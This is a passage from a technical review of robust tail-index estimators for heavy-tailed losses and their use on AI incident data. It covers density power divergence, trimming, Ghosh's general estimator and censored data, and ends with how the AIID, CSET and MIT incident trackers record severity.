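d(f, g) = ∫ [g^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) · g^α · f + (1/α) · f^(1+α)] dx

The estimate is the parameter value that minimizes the divergence. As the tuning parameter α approaches 0, the method becomes maximum likelihood, which for a Pareto tail gives the Hill estimator. At α = 1, the divergence is the integrated squared difference between the two densities. Values in between trade efficiency for robustness.

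The effect is easier to see in the equation for γ. Let Y(i) = L(i)/L(k+1) be the ratio of each loss to the threshold. The estimate solves

(1/k) · Σ w(i) · [γ − log Y(i)] = αγ(γ + 1) / (1 + α + αγ)²

where the weights are w(i) = Y(i)^(−α(1 + 1/γ)). When α = 0, every weight is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so γ is the average of log Y(i), the Hill estimate. When α is positive, the weight falls as the loss grows. The right-hand side corrects for the fact that genuine large losses also lose weight, so that the estimate still converges to the true γ if the tail is exactly Pareto.

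With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a loss ten times the threshold has a weight of 0.50, and one 3,317 times the threshold has a weight of 0.09. Raising α to 0.5 reduces these weights to 0.03 and about 0.000005. The logarithm of the loss grows much more slowly than the weight shrinks, so the influence function is bounded and eventually falls back towards a constant.

An enormous error can therefore distort the estimate less than a moderate one. For γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the loss that raises the estimate most is about 46 times the threshold. For α = 0.5, it is only about three times the threshold, a size that is common in genuine data.

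### Estimators based on this idea

In 2004, Vandewalle and colleagues proposed a robust regression on the log-ratios. Ghosh credits them with showing why extreme value and robust statistics should be combined, but finds the method computationally complicated and notes that they did not study its properties extensively through simulation or theory. Their later estimator, in *A robust estimator for the tail index of Pareto-type distributions* (2007), minimizes the integrated squared error, which corresponds to α = 1. It also uses partial density component estimation, in which the fitted density can account for only part of the data, so the remaining observations don't have to fit the Pareto model.

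Kim and Lee (2008), in *Estimation of a tail index based on minimum density power divergence*, applied the general divergence to dependent data. They assumed strong mixing, meaning that observations far enough apart in the sequence are nearly independent. Under this and further regularity conditions, they proved that the estimator converges to the true γ and is approximately normal in large samples. In simulations, it was robust to outliers. The result is relevant to incident records, whose entries can be dependent, but it does not cover dependence from a cause that affects the whole record.

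These estimators can still be biased when a tail is only roughly Pareto. Dierckx, Goegebeur and Guillou (2013), in *An asymptotically unbiased minimum density power divergence estimator for the Pareto-tail index*, reduced this bias by fitting an extended Pareto distribution, which includes a term for the departure from an exact Pareto form.

Minkah, de Wet and Ghosh (2021), in *Robust estimation of Pareto-type tail index through an exponential regression model*, started from the scaled log-spacings instead. When the tail is only roughly Pareto, S(i) is still approximately exponential, but its mean changes with i:

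mean of S(i) ≈ γ + b · [i/(k+1)]^(−ρ)

Here ρ is negative, as before, and b measures the size of the departure. The method estimates γ, b and ρ together and gives less weight to spacings that are large relative to their expected size. In *Robustifying the Hill estimator* (2007), Knight had identified unusually large log-spacings as the source of the estimator's weakness and proposed a simple version with bounded influence.

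Minkah and colleagues compared their estimator with those of Dierckx et al. and Ghosh, whose method also allows for other types of tail. They used samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 observations from Burr, Fréchet and Pareto distributions, with 5% or 15% contamination. The Burr distribution is a common test case because it approaches the Pareto form gradually. For Burr samples, the new estimator generally had a smaller error than both competitors, but at small k Ghosh's estimator had the smaller mean squared error, probably because it doesn't require estimates of b and ρ. For Fréchet samples, the new method and that of Dierckx et al. had similar mean squared errors.

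They recommend an α between 0.30 and 0.35. The estimator's maximum sensitivity to a small amount of contamination drops steeply as α rises to about 0.2 and changes little after that, so a much larger α adds little protection. *Robust extreme quantile estimation for Pareto-type tails through an exponential regression model* (Minkah, de Wet and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to extreme quantiles, such as the loss that only one incident in 10,000 exceeds. In simulations, the extended estimator had less bias and a smaller mean squared error than two existing quantile estimators.

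### A smoother version

Most of these estimators still depend on the choice of k. Mancer, Necir and Meraghni (2025), in *Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index*, tried to reduce this problem by adding a second weight that depends only on an observation's rank. One of their weight functions is

J(s) = (35/16) · (1 − s²)³, with s = i/(k+1)

The rank weight is about 2.2 for the largest losses and close to zero for those near the threshold. When k increases by one, the new observation therefore gets almost no weight, and the estimate changes smoothly. Protection against outliers still comes from the density power divergence, because the rank weight favours the largest values and so provides none.

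In simulations on clean samples of 300 and 1,000 observations, the version with rank weights consistently did better than the one without them, especially for larger α. To test robustness, the researchers drew 2,000 samples of 500 observations from Burr and Fréchet distributions with γ = 0.6. They replaced an average of 10% of the observations with draws from distributions with γ = 2, and set α to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Contamination affected every estimator, but the robust version had less bias and a smaller mean squared error than the same rank-weighted estimator without the divergence. They report these results only as graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

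They also found that under contamination the errors became smaller as k increased. This is probably because contamination that makes up 10% of the whole sample makes up far more of the largest values. When both distributions are Fréchet, about 84% of the ten largest values come from the heavier-tailed one, compared with 56% of the 25 largest and 37% of the 50 largest. A small k therefore selects mostly contamination, and no weighting scheme can be expected to recover a pattern that most of the selected data don't follow.

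The right target is 0.6 if the other 10% of observations are errors. If they are real incidents of a rarer and more dangerous kind, the robust estimate describes only the ordinary incidents and leaves out the ones that determine the risk of a catastrophe. The tail index of the whole mixture is 2, because the heavier component eventually dominates.

### When some losses are known only to exceed an amount

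A record may give only a lower bound for a loss, for example because an insurer paid up to the policy limit and nobody recorded the rest. Statisticians call such a loss right-censored. If an analyst treats these lower bounds as full losses, the tail will look too light.

*Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (Guesmia, Necir and Meraghni, 2025) adapts the equation for γ to censored losses. Only fully observed losses enter the sum. Each has a weight from the Nelson–Aalen estimator, a standard method in survival analysis, instead of 1/k. These weights compensate for the censored losses. The density power weights work as before. The theory requires the censoring limits to be independent of the losses and more than half of the extreme observations to be uncensored.

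In simulations that included contamination levels of 15% and 40%, the usual estimators for censored data deteriorated badly, while the robust ones remained fairly stable. An earlier version of the study had more mixed results. In its 2,000 samples of 1,000 observations, a larger α clearly helped when γ was 0.3 and censoring was heavy, but tended to make the estimates less accurate when γ was 0.5 and there was less censoring.

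They then applied the method to 1,500 insurance losses, 34 of them censored. About 76% of the extreme observations were uncensored, so the condition held. With k = 73, the estimate of γ was 0.745 for α = 0.01 and rose to 0.773 for α = 0.1, 0.820 for α = 0.3 and 0.845 for α = 0.5.

More robustness made the tail look heavier, not lighter as one would expect if a few exaggerated claims had inflated the estimate. The researchers saw no clear evidence of contamination in these data. The change may instead come from a tail that is not exactly Pareto, since a larger α gives more influence to losses near the threshold. The choice of α alone changed γ by 0.1, which more than doubles the estimated exceedance probability at a thousand times the threshold.

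The method either did not converge or gave unreliable results on survival times for 2,754 Australian men with AIDS, where only 29% of the extreme observations were uncensored. The earlier version of the study had used the same data to demonstrate robustness. When it replaced the ten longest survival times with artificial values of up to 365,000 days (1,000 years), the robust estimates hardly changed. Evidently, an estimate can be stable under contamination even when the conditions for trusting it do not hold.

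### What robustness costs, and how each method fails

On clean Pareto data, trimming k0 of k observations leaves an efficiency of 1 − k0/k, so dropping five of 100 lowers it to 95%. With down-weighting, efficiency depends on α and on the tail. At γ = 0.5, the basic density power estimator has a large-sample efficiency of about 94% for α = 0.1 and 57% for α = 0.5. At γ = 1, the efficiency for α = 0.5 falls to 51%, so 100 losses give about as much precision as 51 would with the Hill estimator.

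The ten-loss sample shows how differently the methods react to errors:

| Estimator | Correct record | Largest loss × 10 | Largest loss × 1,000 | Two largest × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.83 |
| Trimmed Hill, k0 = 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.99 |
| Trimmed Hill, automatic k0 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Density power, α = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Density power, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

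Automatic trimming handles gross errors well but misses the moderate one. Down-weighting with α = 0.1 reduces the effect of every error without removing it, and works less well when a second loss is wrong. With α = 0.5, the estimate stays between 0.46 and 0.53 in every case, but on correct data it is only about as precise as if it used six losses instead of ten. The differences in the first column are too small to be meaningful, since the standard error of the Hill estimate alone is 0.14.

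When k is small, the trimming test may have too few good spacings to detect a bad one, and down-weighting may have too few good losses to establish which values are improbable. Beran and Schell (2012), in *On robust tail index estimation*, designed an estimator for samples of up to 100, where Hill-type estimates fluctuate strongly. It fits a Pareto model to more of the sample and limits the influence of small values that do not fit the model, but it does not guard against exaggerated losses at the top.

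For a short list of AI losses, the trimming test is probably most useful for deciding which entries to check first. An analyst can also compute the density power estimate for several values of α. If these estimates differ sharply from the Hill estimate, a few large losses may be responsible.

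## Can one robust estimator work on all three types of tail?

The robust estimators described so far assume a Pareto-type tail, so they return a positive γ even for losses with a finite maximum. Ghosh's estimator can return a positive, zero or negative value. It resists outliers well in large samples that fit its model closely, but with only ten losses it gives almost no protection against one bad record. Even in a large sample, it can make a log-normal tail look Pareto-type.

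### Why the tail type of AI harm is unknown

Hydrologists and fire insurers have decades of records to suggest which type of tail they face. For AI losses, any of the three types is plausible. A trading agent with a fixed budget can lose only that budget and whatever it can borrow, so its losses have a finite upper limit. If a loss is the product of many independent factors, such as the number of users, the time before anyone notices and the cost per user, it will tend towards a log-normal distribution, which has a Gumbel-type tail. If a defect harms everyone who uses a model, and the number of users per model has a Pareto-type tail, then the harm also has a Pareto-type tail.

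One database may contain all three types of tail. In theory, the heaviest component eventually dominates, but a few hundred incidents may not extend far enough into the tail for this to happen. The Hill estimator cannot be used to identify the type of tail because its estimates are never negative.

### General estimators without robustness

Pickands's 1975 paper included a simple estimator for any γ. With L(i) again the i-th largest loss and m a chosen rank, it is

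γ̂ = log₂ { [L(m) − L(2m)] / [L(2m) − L(4m)] }

Moving from L(4m) to L(2m) halves the share of losses that are larger, and moving from L(2m) to L(m) halves it again. In a generalized Pareto tail, each step is 2^γ times as long as the one before. The steps get longer in a Pareto-type tail, stay equal in an exponential one, and shrink in one with an upper limit.

According to *Smoothing the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimators* (2024), the Pickands estimator converges to the true γ whatever its sign, provided that m grows with the sample while m/n shrinks to zero. Adding a constant to every loss does not change the estimate, but including one more large observation can change it considerably. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) also notes that the estimator has relatively high variance. With the 100 largest losses (m = 25) and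 γ = 0.5, its standard error is about 0.39, compared with 0.05 for the Hill estimator.

The moment estimator, which Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan proposed in 1989, corrects the Hill estimate H with the average squared log-excess, Q:

γ̂ = H + 1 − ½ / (1 − H²/Q)

In a Pareto tail, the log-excesses are exponential, so Q is about 2H² and the correction is about zero. In a lighter tail, Q is smaller, so the correction is negative and the estimate can fall below zero. Ghosh describes the estimator as popular and easy to interpret, but says its variance is quite high when γ is negative.

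A third option is to fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over a threshold by maximum likelihood, estimating γ and the scale σ together. The usual large-sample theory holds for γ above −0.5. *Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (Ruckdeschel and Horbenko, 2010) gives an information matrix that implies a standard error for γ of (1 + γ)/√k, compared with γ/√k for the Hill estimator. At γ = 0.5, the generalized Pareto fit therefore needs nine times as many large losses as the Hill estimator to be equally precise. Even with ideal data, it takes about 64 large losses to put an estimate of 0.25 two standard errors away from zero.

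None of these methods was designed to resist outliers.

### Exponential regression on log-ratios

Ghosh built on a model from Matthys and Beirlant (2003), in *Estimating the extreme value index and high quantiles with exponential regression models*. It uses the excesses over the threshold, D(j) = L(j) − L(k+1), and compares each with the next smaller one:

R(j) = j · log[D(j) / D(j+1)], for j = 1 to k − 1

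These resemble the scaled log-spacings of the previous section, except that the analyst subtracts the threshold before taking logarithms. The derivation has four steps:

1. If the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution, then D(j) = σ(e^(γT(j)) − 1)/γ, where T(1) to T(k) are ordered draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. At γ = 0, this becomes D(j) = σT(j).
2. The gap between T(j) and T(j+1) is an exponential variable divided by j, as in the previous section.
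3. A small increase in T raises log D at the rate γ/(1 − e^(−γT)). R(j) is therefore approximately this rate times an exponential variable with mean 1. The scale σ has cancelled.
4. The typical value of e^(−T) at rank j is j/(k+1), and substituting it removes the unknown T.

So R(j) is approximately exponential with mean

θ(j) = γ / [1 − (j/(k+1))^γ]

for γ of either sign, and with mean 1/log[(k+1)/j] at γ = 0. The table gives these means for k = 99.

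| Rank j | γ = −0.5 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.71 |

The expected ratio at the top of the ranking is ten times as large for γ = 0.5 as for γ = −0.5, but by rank 50 it is only 1.4 times as large. Most of the information about the type of tail therefore comes from the few largest losses, where a recording error also does the most damage.

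Matthys and Beirlant estimate γ by maximum likelihood, without restricting its value. Unlike the Hill estimate, theirs does not change if we add a constant to every loss, because the constant cancels in the excesses.

### Ghosh's robust version

Ghosh keeps this model and replaces the likelihood with density power divergence, the measure of misfit that gives less weight to improbable observations. Each R(j) has a different expected value, so the method averages the divergence over the ranks. The estimate is the γ that minimizes

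H(γ) = [1/(k−1)] · Σ θ(j)^(−α) · { 1/(1+α) − [(1+α)/α] · e^(−αR(j)/θ(j)) }

where γ enters through θ(j). Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimating equation

Σ J(j) · { [R(j) − θ(j)] · e^(−αR(j)/θ(j)) + αθ(j)/(1+α)² } = 0

The rank weights are J(j) = (u^γ − 1 − γu^γ log u)(1 − u^γ)^α / γ^(α+2), where u = j/(k+1). If the equation has several solutions, the analyst takes the one with the lowest H(γ).

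At α = 0, the exponential factor equals 1 and the last term in the braces disappears, leaving the likelihood equation of Matthys and Beirlant. R(j) enters that equation linearly, so a large enough ratio can move the estimate by any amount. When α is positive, the exponential factor shrinks faster than R(j) grows, so the influence function is bounded for every type of tail. The last term corrects for lost weight, as in the Pareto version.

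For α = 0.3, a ratio has the most influence when it is about 4.3 times its expected value. With k = 99 and γ = 0.5, this happens when the largest excess is about 11 times the second largest, and a more extreme error has less effect.

The large-sample theory is less complete. Ghosh proves that the estimator converges to the true γ and becomes approximately normal, but only by assuming that the exponential model holds exactly. Ghosh calls this a very strong condition and leaves a more general proof to later work. The assumption affects the standard error because neighbouring ratios depend on the same random distances from the threshold, so they are not independent. For exponential data and α = 0, treating them as independent gives a variance of 2/k, while the correct large-sample value is 1/k. A confidence interval based on the theorem would then be about 40% too wide, and it could be too narrow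 for other values of γ or α.

Mancer and colleagues later proved convergence and normality for their rank-weighted estimator under the usual second-order condition, with k/n shrinking to zero. Their proof covers only Pareto-type tails.

### The simulations

Ghosh tested the estimator on seven distributions. The Student's t, Burr and Fréchet have Pareto-type tails, the log-normal and Weibull have Gumbel-type tails, and the uniform and reversed Burr have finite upper limits. Each test used 100 samples of 500 observations.

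In clean samples, a positive α added a little bias and error to the Matthys–Beirlant estimator. For Student's t, the Hill estimator had the smallest mean squared error but a relatively high bias at small k. Ghosh then replaced 5% or 15% of the observations with contaminating values. In one test, the main data had γ = 0.5 and the contamination had γ = 3. The robust estimator did much better than Matthys–Beirlant, and at large k it had less bias and error than Kim and Lee's estimator for Pareto-type tails. In six further tests, the contamination came from a distribution with another type of tail. For example, a uniform distribution was contaminated by Student's t with γ = 3. A positive α reduced bias and error in all six.

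For zero or negative γ, however, Ghosh compared the method only with non-robust estimators. The results therefore show that down-weighting is better than no down-weighting on such tails, but not that this estimator is the best way to do it. With 100 samples per test, the estimated mean squared errors are uncertain by roughly 14%, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

In the comparison by Minkah and colleagues from the previous section, the two methods designed only for Pareto-type tails did far better than Ghosh's general method on Fréchet samples, although Ghosh's was competitive on exact Pareto samples. An analyst with good reason to expect a Pareto-type tail therefore loses accuracy by using the general method.

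### How large should k be?

Ghosh recommends an α of about 0.3, because larger values added little protection in the simulations. For k, Ghosh recommends between two fifths and half of the whole sample. Bias and error fell as k increased and levelled off in that range. Ghosh suggests that the exponential model becomes a better approximation as k grows.

Tail theory predicts the opposite. In *Simultaneous Tail Index Estimation*, Beirlant and Goegebeur (2004) give the standard warning that a large k brings in observations that are not really informative about the tail.

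The choice of test distributions explains part of the conflict. The Burr distribution in the clean-data test, with P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x), and the uniform distribution are both exactly generalized Pareto above every threshold. A large k therefore reduces random error without adding bias from the lower part of the sample, but this is not guaranteed for real losses.

The general method overestimates γ for the standard log-normal, another of the seven, whose true γ is 0. With k = n/2, the Matthys–Beirlant estimate approaches about 0.29 as the sample grows. A robust version approaches nearly the same value, because a generalized Pareto distribution with γ near 0.3 closely fits the upper half of a log-normal. This is clearly better than the Hill estimate of 0.80, but with 250 large losses, 0.29 is several standard errors above zero, and most analysts would conclude that the tail is Pareto-type.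 For a log-normal with σ = 2, which is closer to many financial losses, the general estimate approaches about 0.9, which would mean infinite variance.

Tying k to the sample size also causes a problem for incident records. If a database starts to include minor incidents and doubles in length, the recommended k doubles too, even though the severe incidents are unchanged.

### Light speeds, fire claims and incomes

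Ghosh applied the method to three datasets, using a bias-corrected version that estimates two more parameters alongside γ. The influence functions and simulations described above are for the version that estimates only γ.

The smallest dataset is Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light. Two of them are far too low, and a normal distribution fits the other 64 very well, so γ should be 0. The two outliers can affect an upper-tail estimate only if the analyst reverses the sign of the data. With k = 15, the estimate was 0.55 without robustness, −0.007 with α = 0.1 and 0.0000 with α = 0.2.

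From α = 0.4 upwards, the estimates equal the true value of zero to ten decimal places, which is suspiciously accurate. An estimate based on 14 ratios has a standard error of at least about 0.26 and would almost never land so close. The numerical search may have stopped at zero because the formula for θ(j) takes a special form there. Also, 14 ratios are few for fitting three parameters, and k = 15 is below the range Ghosh recommends.

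The second dataset contains 2,492 Danish fire insurance claims. The three largest are 263, 152 and 145 million kroner, and all the others are below 66 million. Ghosh took k = 950 and made two contaminated versions of the data, one with the largest claim raised to 10,000 million and one with the three largest capped at 70 million. Capping matters for AI records because a severity scale with a top category has a similar effect.

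| α | Original claims | Largest raised to 10,000 | Three largest capped at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −1.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.82 | −1.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

With α = 0.3, the estimate changes only from 0.78 to 0.80 or 0.65, though the drop to 0.65 makes a claim a thousand times the threshold about six times less likely. With α = 0.1, the capped claims still give an absurd result, so a small α is not always enough.

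The difference within the original data is larger. The non-robust estimate of γ was 0.50, and the robust estimate, with α = 0.3, was 0.78. The higher estimate makes the thousandfold claim about 140 times as likely. The largest claims may pull the non-robust estimate down, or the model may fit the smaller claims poorly. Ghosh does not say which estimate is closer to the truth, and the robust estimate's stability doesn't show that it is more accurate.

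The drop to −1.62 is also suspicious. Capping three claims changes only three of the 949 ratios, which should lower γ by about 0.03, according to a rough calculation with the one-parameter equation. Raising the largest claim to 10,000 should add about 0.04, but the table shows an increase of 0.33. Most of the fragility therefore seems to come from the bias correction, or from the numerical search for its extra parameters. An analyst would probably notice the problem anyway, since a γ below −1 implies that claims become more common as they approach the upper limit.

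The third dataset is a synthetic sample of Austrian incomes without outliers. The Hill estimate with k = 100 was 0.23, and it rose to 0.27 when Ghosh replaced the largest income with 10 million. With k = 1,500, the general estimator gave 0.30 on the altered data at α = 0 and 0.23 at α = 0.3. This example is the most convincing of the three because the right answer is fairly clear and the sample is large.

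### What happens with ten losses

Ghosh also calculated the greatest effect that a tiny share of contamination can have on the estimate. This effect falls as α and k increase, and it is small for every type of tail once α is at least 0.3 and k is at least 100. If k is no more than half of the sample, a k of 100 requires at least 200 losses measured on the same scale.

The ten-loss sample from the earlier sections, which has a true γ of 0.5, shows how the general estimators behave with far fewer:

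| Estimator | Correct record | Largest loss × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| Pickands, m = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moment | 0.13 | 1.52 |
| Generalized Pareto likelihood | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| Matthys–Beirlant | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| Ghosh, α = 0.3 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

Every general estimator except Pickands's is more sensitive to the error than the Hill estimator. The Matthys–Beirlant equation gives more than a third of its weight to the ratio for the largest loss, whereas the Hill estimator weights all ten log-excesses equally. Ghosh's method limits the influence of that ratio, but the limit is too high to help when there are only eight other ratios to outweigh it.

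The Pickands estimate stays the same because it uses only the second, fourth and eighth largest losses. It matches the true value exactly by luck, since its standard error here is about 1.4. None of the first differences in the table is large enough to matter either. On ten correct losses, the generalized Pareto estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so it is compatible with any of the three types of tail.

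A robust estimator for Pareto-type tails does much better on this sample. With α = 0.5, the density power estimate in the previous section moved only from 0.53 to 0.49, which was possible because the estimator assumes a Pareto-type tail. With so few losses, an analyst can hardly protect the estimate against a bad record without assuming the type of tail.

### Other robust estimators for any tail type

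Juárez and Schucany (2004), in *Robust and efficient estimation for the generalized Pareto distribution*, applied density power divergence to the shape and scale of that distribution, which covers all three types of tail. Ghosh overlooks this work in writing that earlier robust estimators each worked on only one type. Juárez and Schucany's theory holds for γ above −(1+α)/(2+α), or about −0.57 when α = 0.3. Ghosh's simulations do not include their estimator, so it is unclear whether the regression on log-ratios improves on it.

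For the same model, Ruckdeschel and Horbenko derived the robust estimator with the smallest worst-case mean squared error over every form of contamination up to a given share of the sample. They also developed a version for when that share is unknown. The optimality is a large-sample result, but in their simulations it held for samples as small as 40. They assume the threshold is known, whereas an analyst of AI losses would have to choose one. Still, for a list of 40 to 100 large losses, their estimator looks like a better starting point than Ghosh's method.

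Huet and Prosdocimi (2025), in *Robust and efficient estimation for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, applied density power divergence to block maxima, such as the highest river flow of each year. Their proof covers the same range of γ and assumes that the maxima follow the model exactly. They prefer an α of 0.05 or 0.1, because larger values make the estimates less accurate when the tail is heavy. In clean samples of 100 with γ = 0.8, the average error at α = 0.1 was 23% larger than for maximum likelihood, and at α = 0.3 it was 56% larger.

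Their flood data, however, needed stronger protection against outliers. At four British gauging stations, between 4% and 9% of the annual maxima were abnormally low because they came from years with little or no flood. At one station, maximum likelihood gave γ = −0.35 with these years and −0.07 without them. The robust estimate was still −0.32 with α = 0.1, but −0.10 with α = 0.3. At another station, removing the low years changed the estimate of γ from −0.08 to 0.19 and raised the estimated 100-year flow from 302 to 382 cubic metres per second. The robust estimate with α = 0.3 was 0.01, and its standard error of 0.16 was too large to determine the type of tail.

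An analyst who used the worst AI incident of each month would face the same problem. A few months with no serious case reported could push the estimate of γ below zero, which would wrongly imply that harm has an upper limit.

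## How do AI incident databases record severity?

Every estimator described so far needs a list of losses, but no public collection of AI incidents includes one. Some collections rate each incident, a few count deaths or injuries, and the AIID's main records contain no measure of severity.

Besides loss amounts, the analyst would need to know the level above which a collection should contain every incident, because tail-index estimators treat the losses above the threshold as a complete set, or at least a fair sample of one. The collection also has to divide harm into events consistently. Suppose the largest loss in the ten-loss sample, $3.3 million, came from a fraud campaign that cost four victims the same amount each. If each victim's loss were recorded separately, the four records would be about $0.83 million each, below the $1 million threshold, and the Hill estimate would fall from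 0.44 to 0.36. If the database instead contained separate records for the campaign and its main episode, with nearly the same loss, the estimate would rise to 0.51.

### The AI Incident Database

According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors decide whether an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Near harm requires an outside intervention. For example, an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

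The minimum severity for inclusion is low, and editors decide case by case whether an incident meets it. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension may qualify, but a chatbot outage does not, however many people it affects, unless someone documents a serious consequence. The low minimum matters little for a tail estimate, which uses only the largest incidents. A bigger problem is that nobody knows above what level of harm the database is complete, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the database as a census.

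Each incident has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. No field records an amount or a severity rating. The harmed-party field names a group, such as "elderly scam victims", without giving its size.

Amounts do appear in the news articles and court documents attached to an incident. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a scam that cost $25.6 million. But an analyst has to read the reports to find such figures, including the latest ones, because when a new report corrects a figure, editors attach it to the existing incident and rewrite the description only if the essential facts have changed.

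Incident databases define what counts as one incident more clearly than they record its severity, though not entirely consistently. A later lawsuit or a second newspaper article does not create a new incident. A coordinated campaign can be one incident, but editors usually prefer separate records when the victims, dates or countries are distinct and well documented. They may also keep a record of the whole campaign and a linked record of one event within it. An analyst who adds up losses or fits a tail would have to find these pairs and choose one record from each.

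Incidents also differ greatly in how many separate cases of harm they combine. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024, with one conversation each, and 12 in 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of the increase in conversations comes from two entries, one based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. A tail-index estimator would treat each entry as a single very large event, although both summarise many separate conversations.

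Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to file an aggregate study as an "issue", a separate category for hazards and general concerns, if it reports a pattern without identifiable events. If editors also apply this rule to older records, fewer such studies should remain among the incidents.

### CSETv0: ratings for 100 incidents

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has produced two sets of annotations for the AIID. The first, CSETv0, dates from 2021 and covers 100 incidents. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the following levels and counts, with the definitions shortened here:

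| Overall severity | Harm that occurred or, above Negligible, nearly occurred | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, society, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or material effects on finances, property, society, politics or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people gravely injured or killed, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
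| Critical | Many people killed, or serious national or global disruption | Not listed |
| Unclear or unknown | | 16 |

The counts add up to 99. The page shows at most five values per field, so the remaining incident may be Critical.

A near miss can get the same severity level as an incident that caused harm. For example, a car that kills a pedestrian and a car that almost does can both be rated Severe. Grouping them makes sense to a safety engineer, since the two events may have the same cause, but it is a serious flaw for tail estimation because one event caused a death and the other may have caused no harm. A separate field distinguishes near misses from actual harm, with 15 incidents in the first category and 41 in the second, but the other 44 are unclear.

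Another field records whether anyone died, and it is true for eight incidents. At most seven of the 100 incidents can be Severe or Critical, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower or unclear rating, although the definition of Moderate excludes deaths. The field also does not record how many people died. It would be "true" both for the self-driving Uber that killed one pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and for the two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

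CSETv0 has a free-text field for total financial cost, the only field for money in either set of CSET annotations. Annotators fill it in if a report states or estimates the cost. The field probably contains few amounts, because only 12 of the 100 incidents involve financial harm.

### CSETv1: counts of deaths and injuries

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced the framework behind the second set, CSETv1. The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. It also separates tangible harm that happened from tangible harm that might have. When a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, it counts as a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps aside at the last second, and a harm issue if the junction is empty.

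CSETv1 uses this distinction for its "tangible harm level", which is easy to mistake for a severity rating. The level describes how close the harm came to happening, so a scraped knee and a plane crash both count as harm events. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and how widely harm spreads to future versions of the framework.

Annotators for the AI Incident Database record the number of people killed and the number injured, and they mark whether any quantity is an estimate, according to the field list in *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. The number killed is the best measure of severity in these annotations because it is an amount with a natural zero, and because Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators identify deaths more consistently than any other harm. The number injured is less useful because a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. The annotations have no field for money and no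 overall severity rating.

CSETv1 covers only part of the AIID. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports 214 classified incidents, and CSET says it had classified nearly 300 when it stopped annotating in June 2024. The AIID has since grown to about 1,600 incidents. If 8% of the 300 were fatal, as in CSETv0, about 24 incidents would involve deaths, and many of these probably involved only one death.

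Not all annotated incidents meet CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 28 annotated incidents come from transport and storage, but only 21 of those meet the definition, so an analyst has to choose which set to use before counting deaths.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers far more of the AIID because a language model rates the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version, which sent two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model summarised the reports, identified the types of harm and classified the risk. In the second, it rated the severity of each type of harm using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had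 contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision so people can trace mistakes.

The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, which covers 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The original scale had ten harm categories: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The current MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Negligible includes both incidents with small losses and incidents with no reported harm of that type.

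In the version that Giudici and colleagues used, each of the ten categories has three ratings, for a total of 30 per incident. The direct rating is for harm directly associated with the incident, the indirect rating is for secondary harm, and the inferred rating is for further harm that the model infers from the available information. Someone who wants to measure documented harm should probably start with the direct ratings and keep the inferred ones separate.

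The tracker can also sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. This helps users find serious cases, but the highest rating is a poor measure of the amount of harm. Mylius does not claim that a level means the same amount of harm in different categories, so a 4 for privacy may not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

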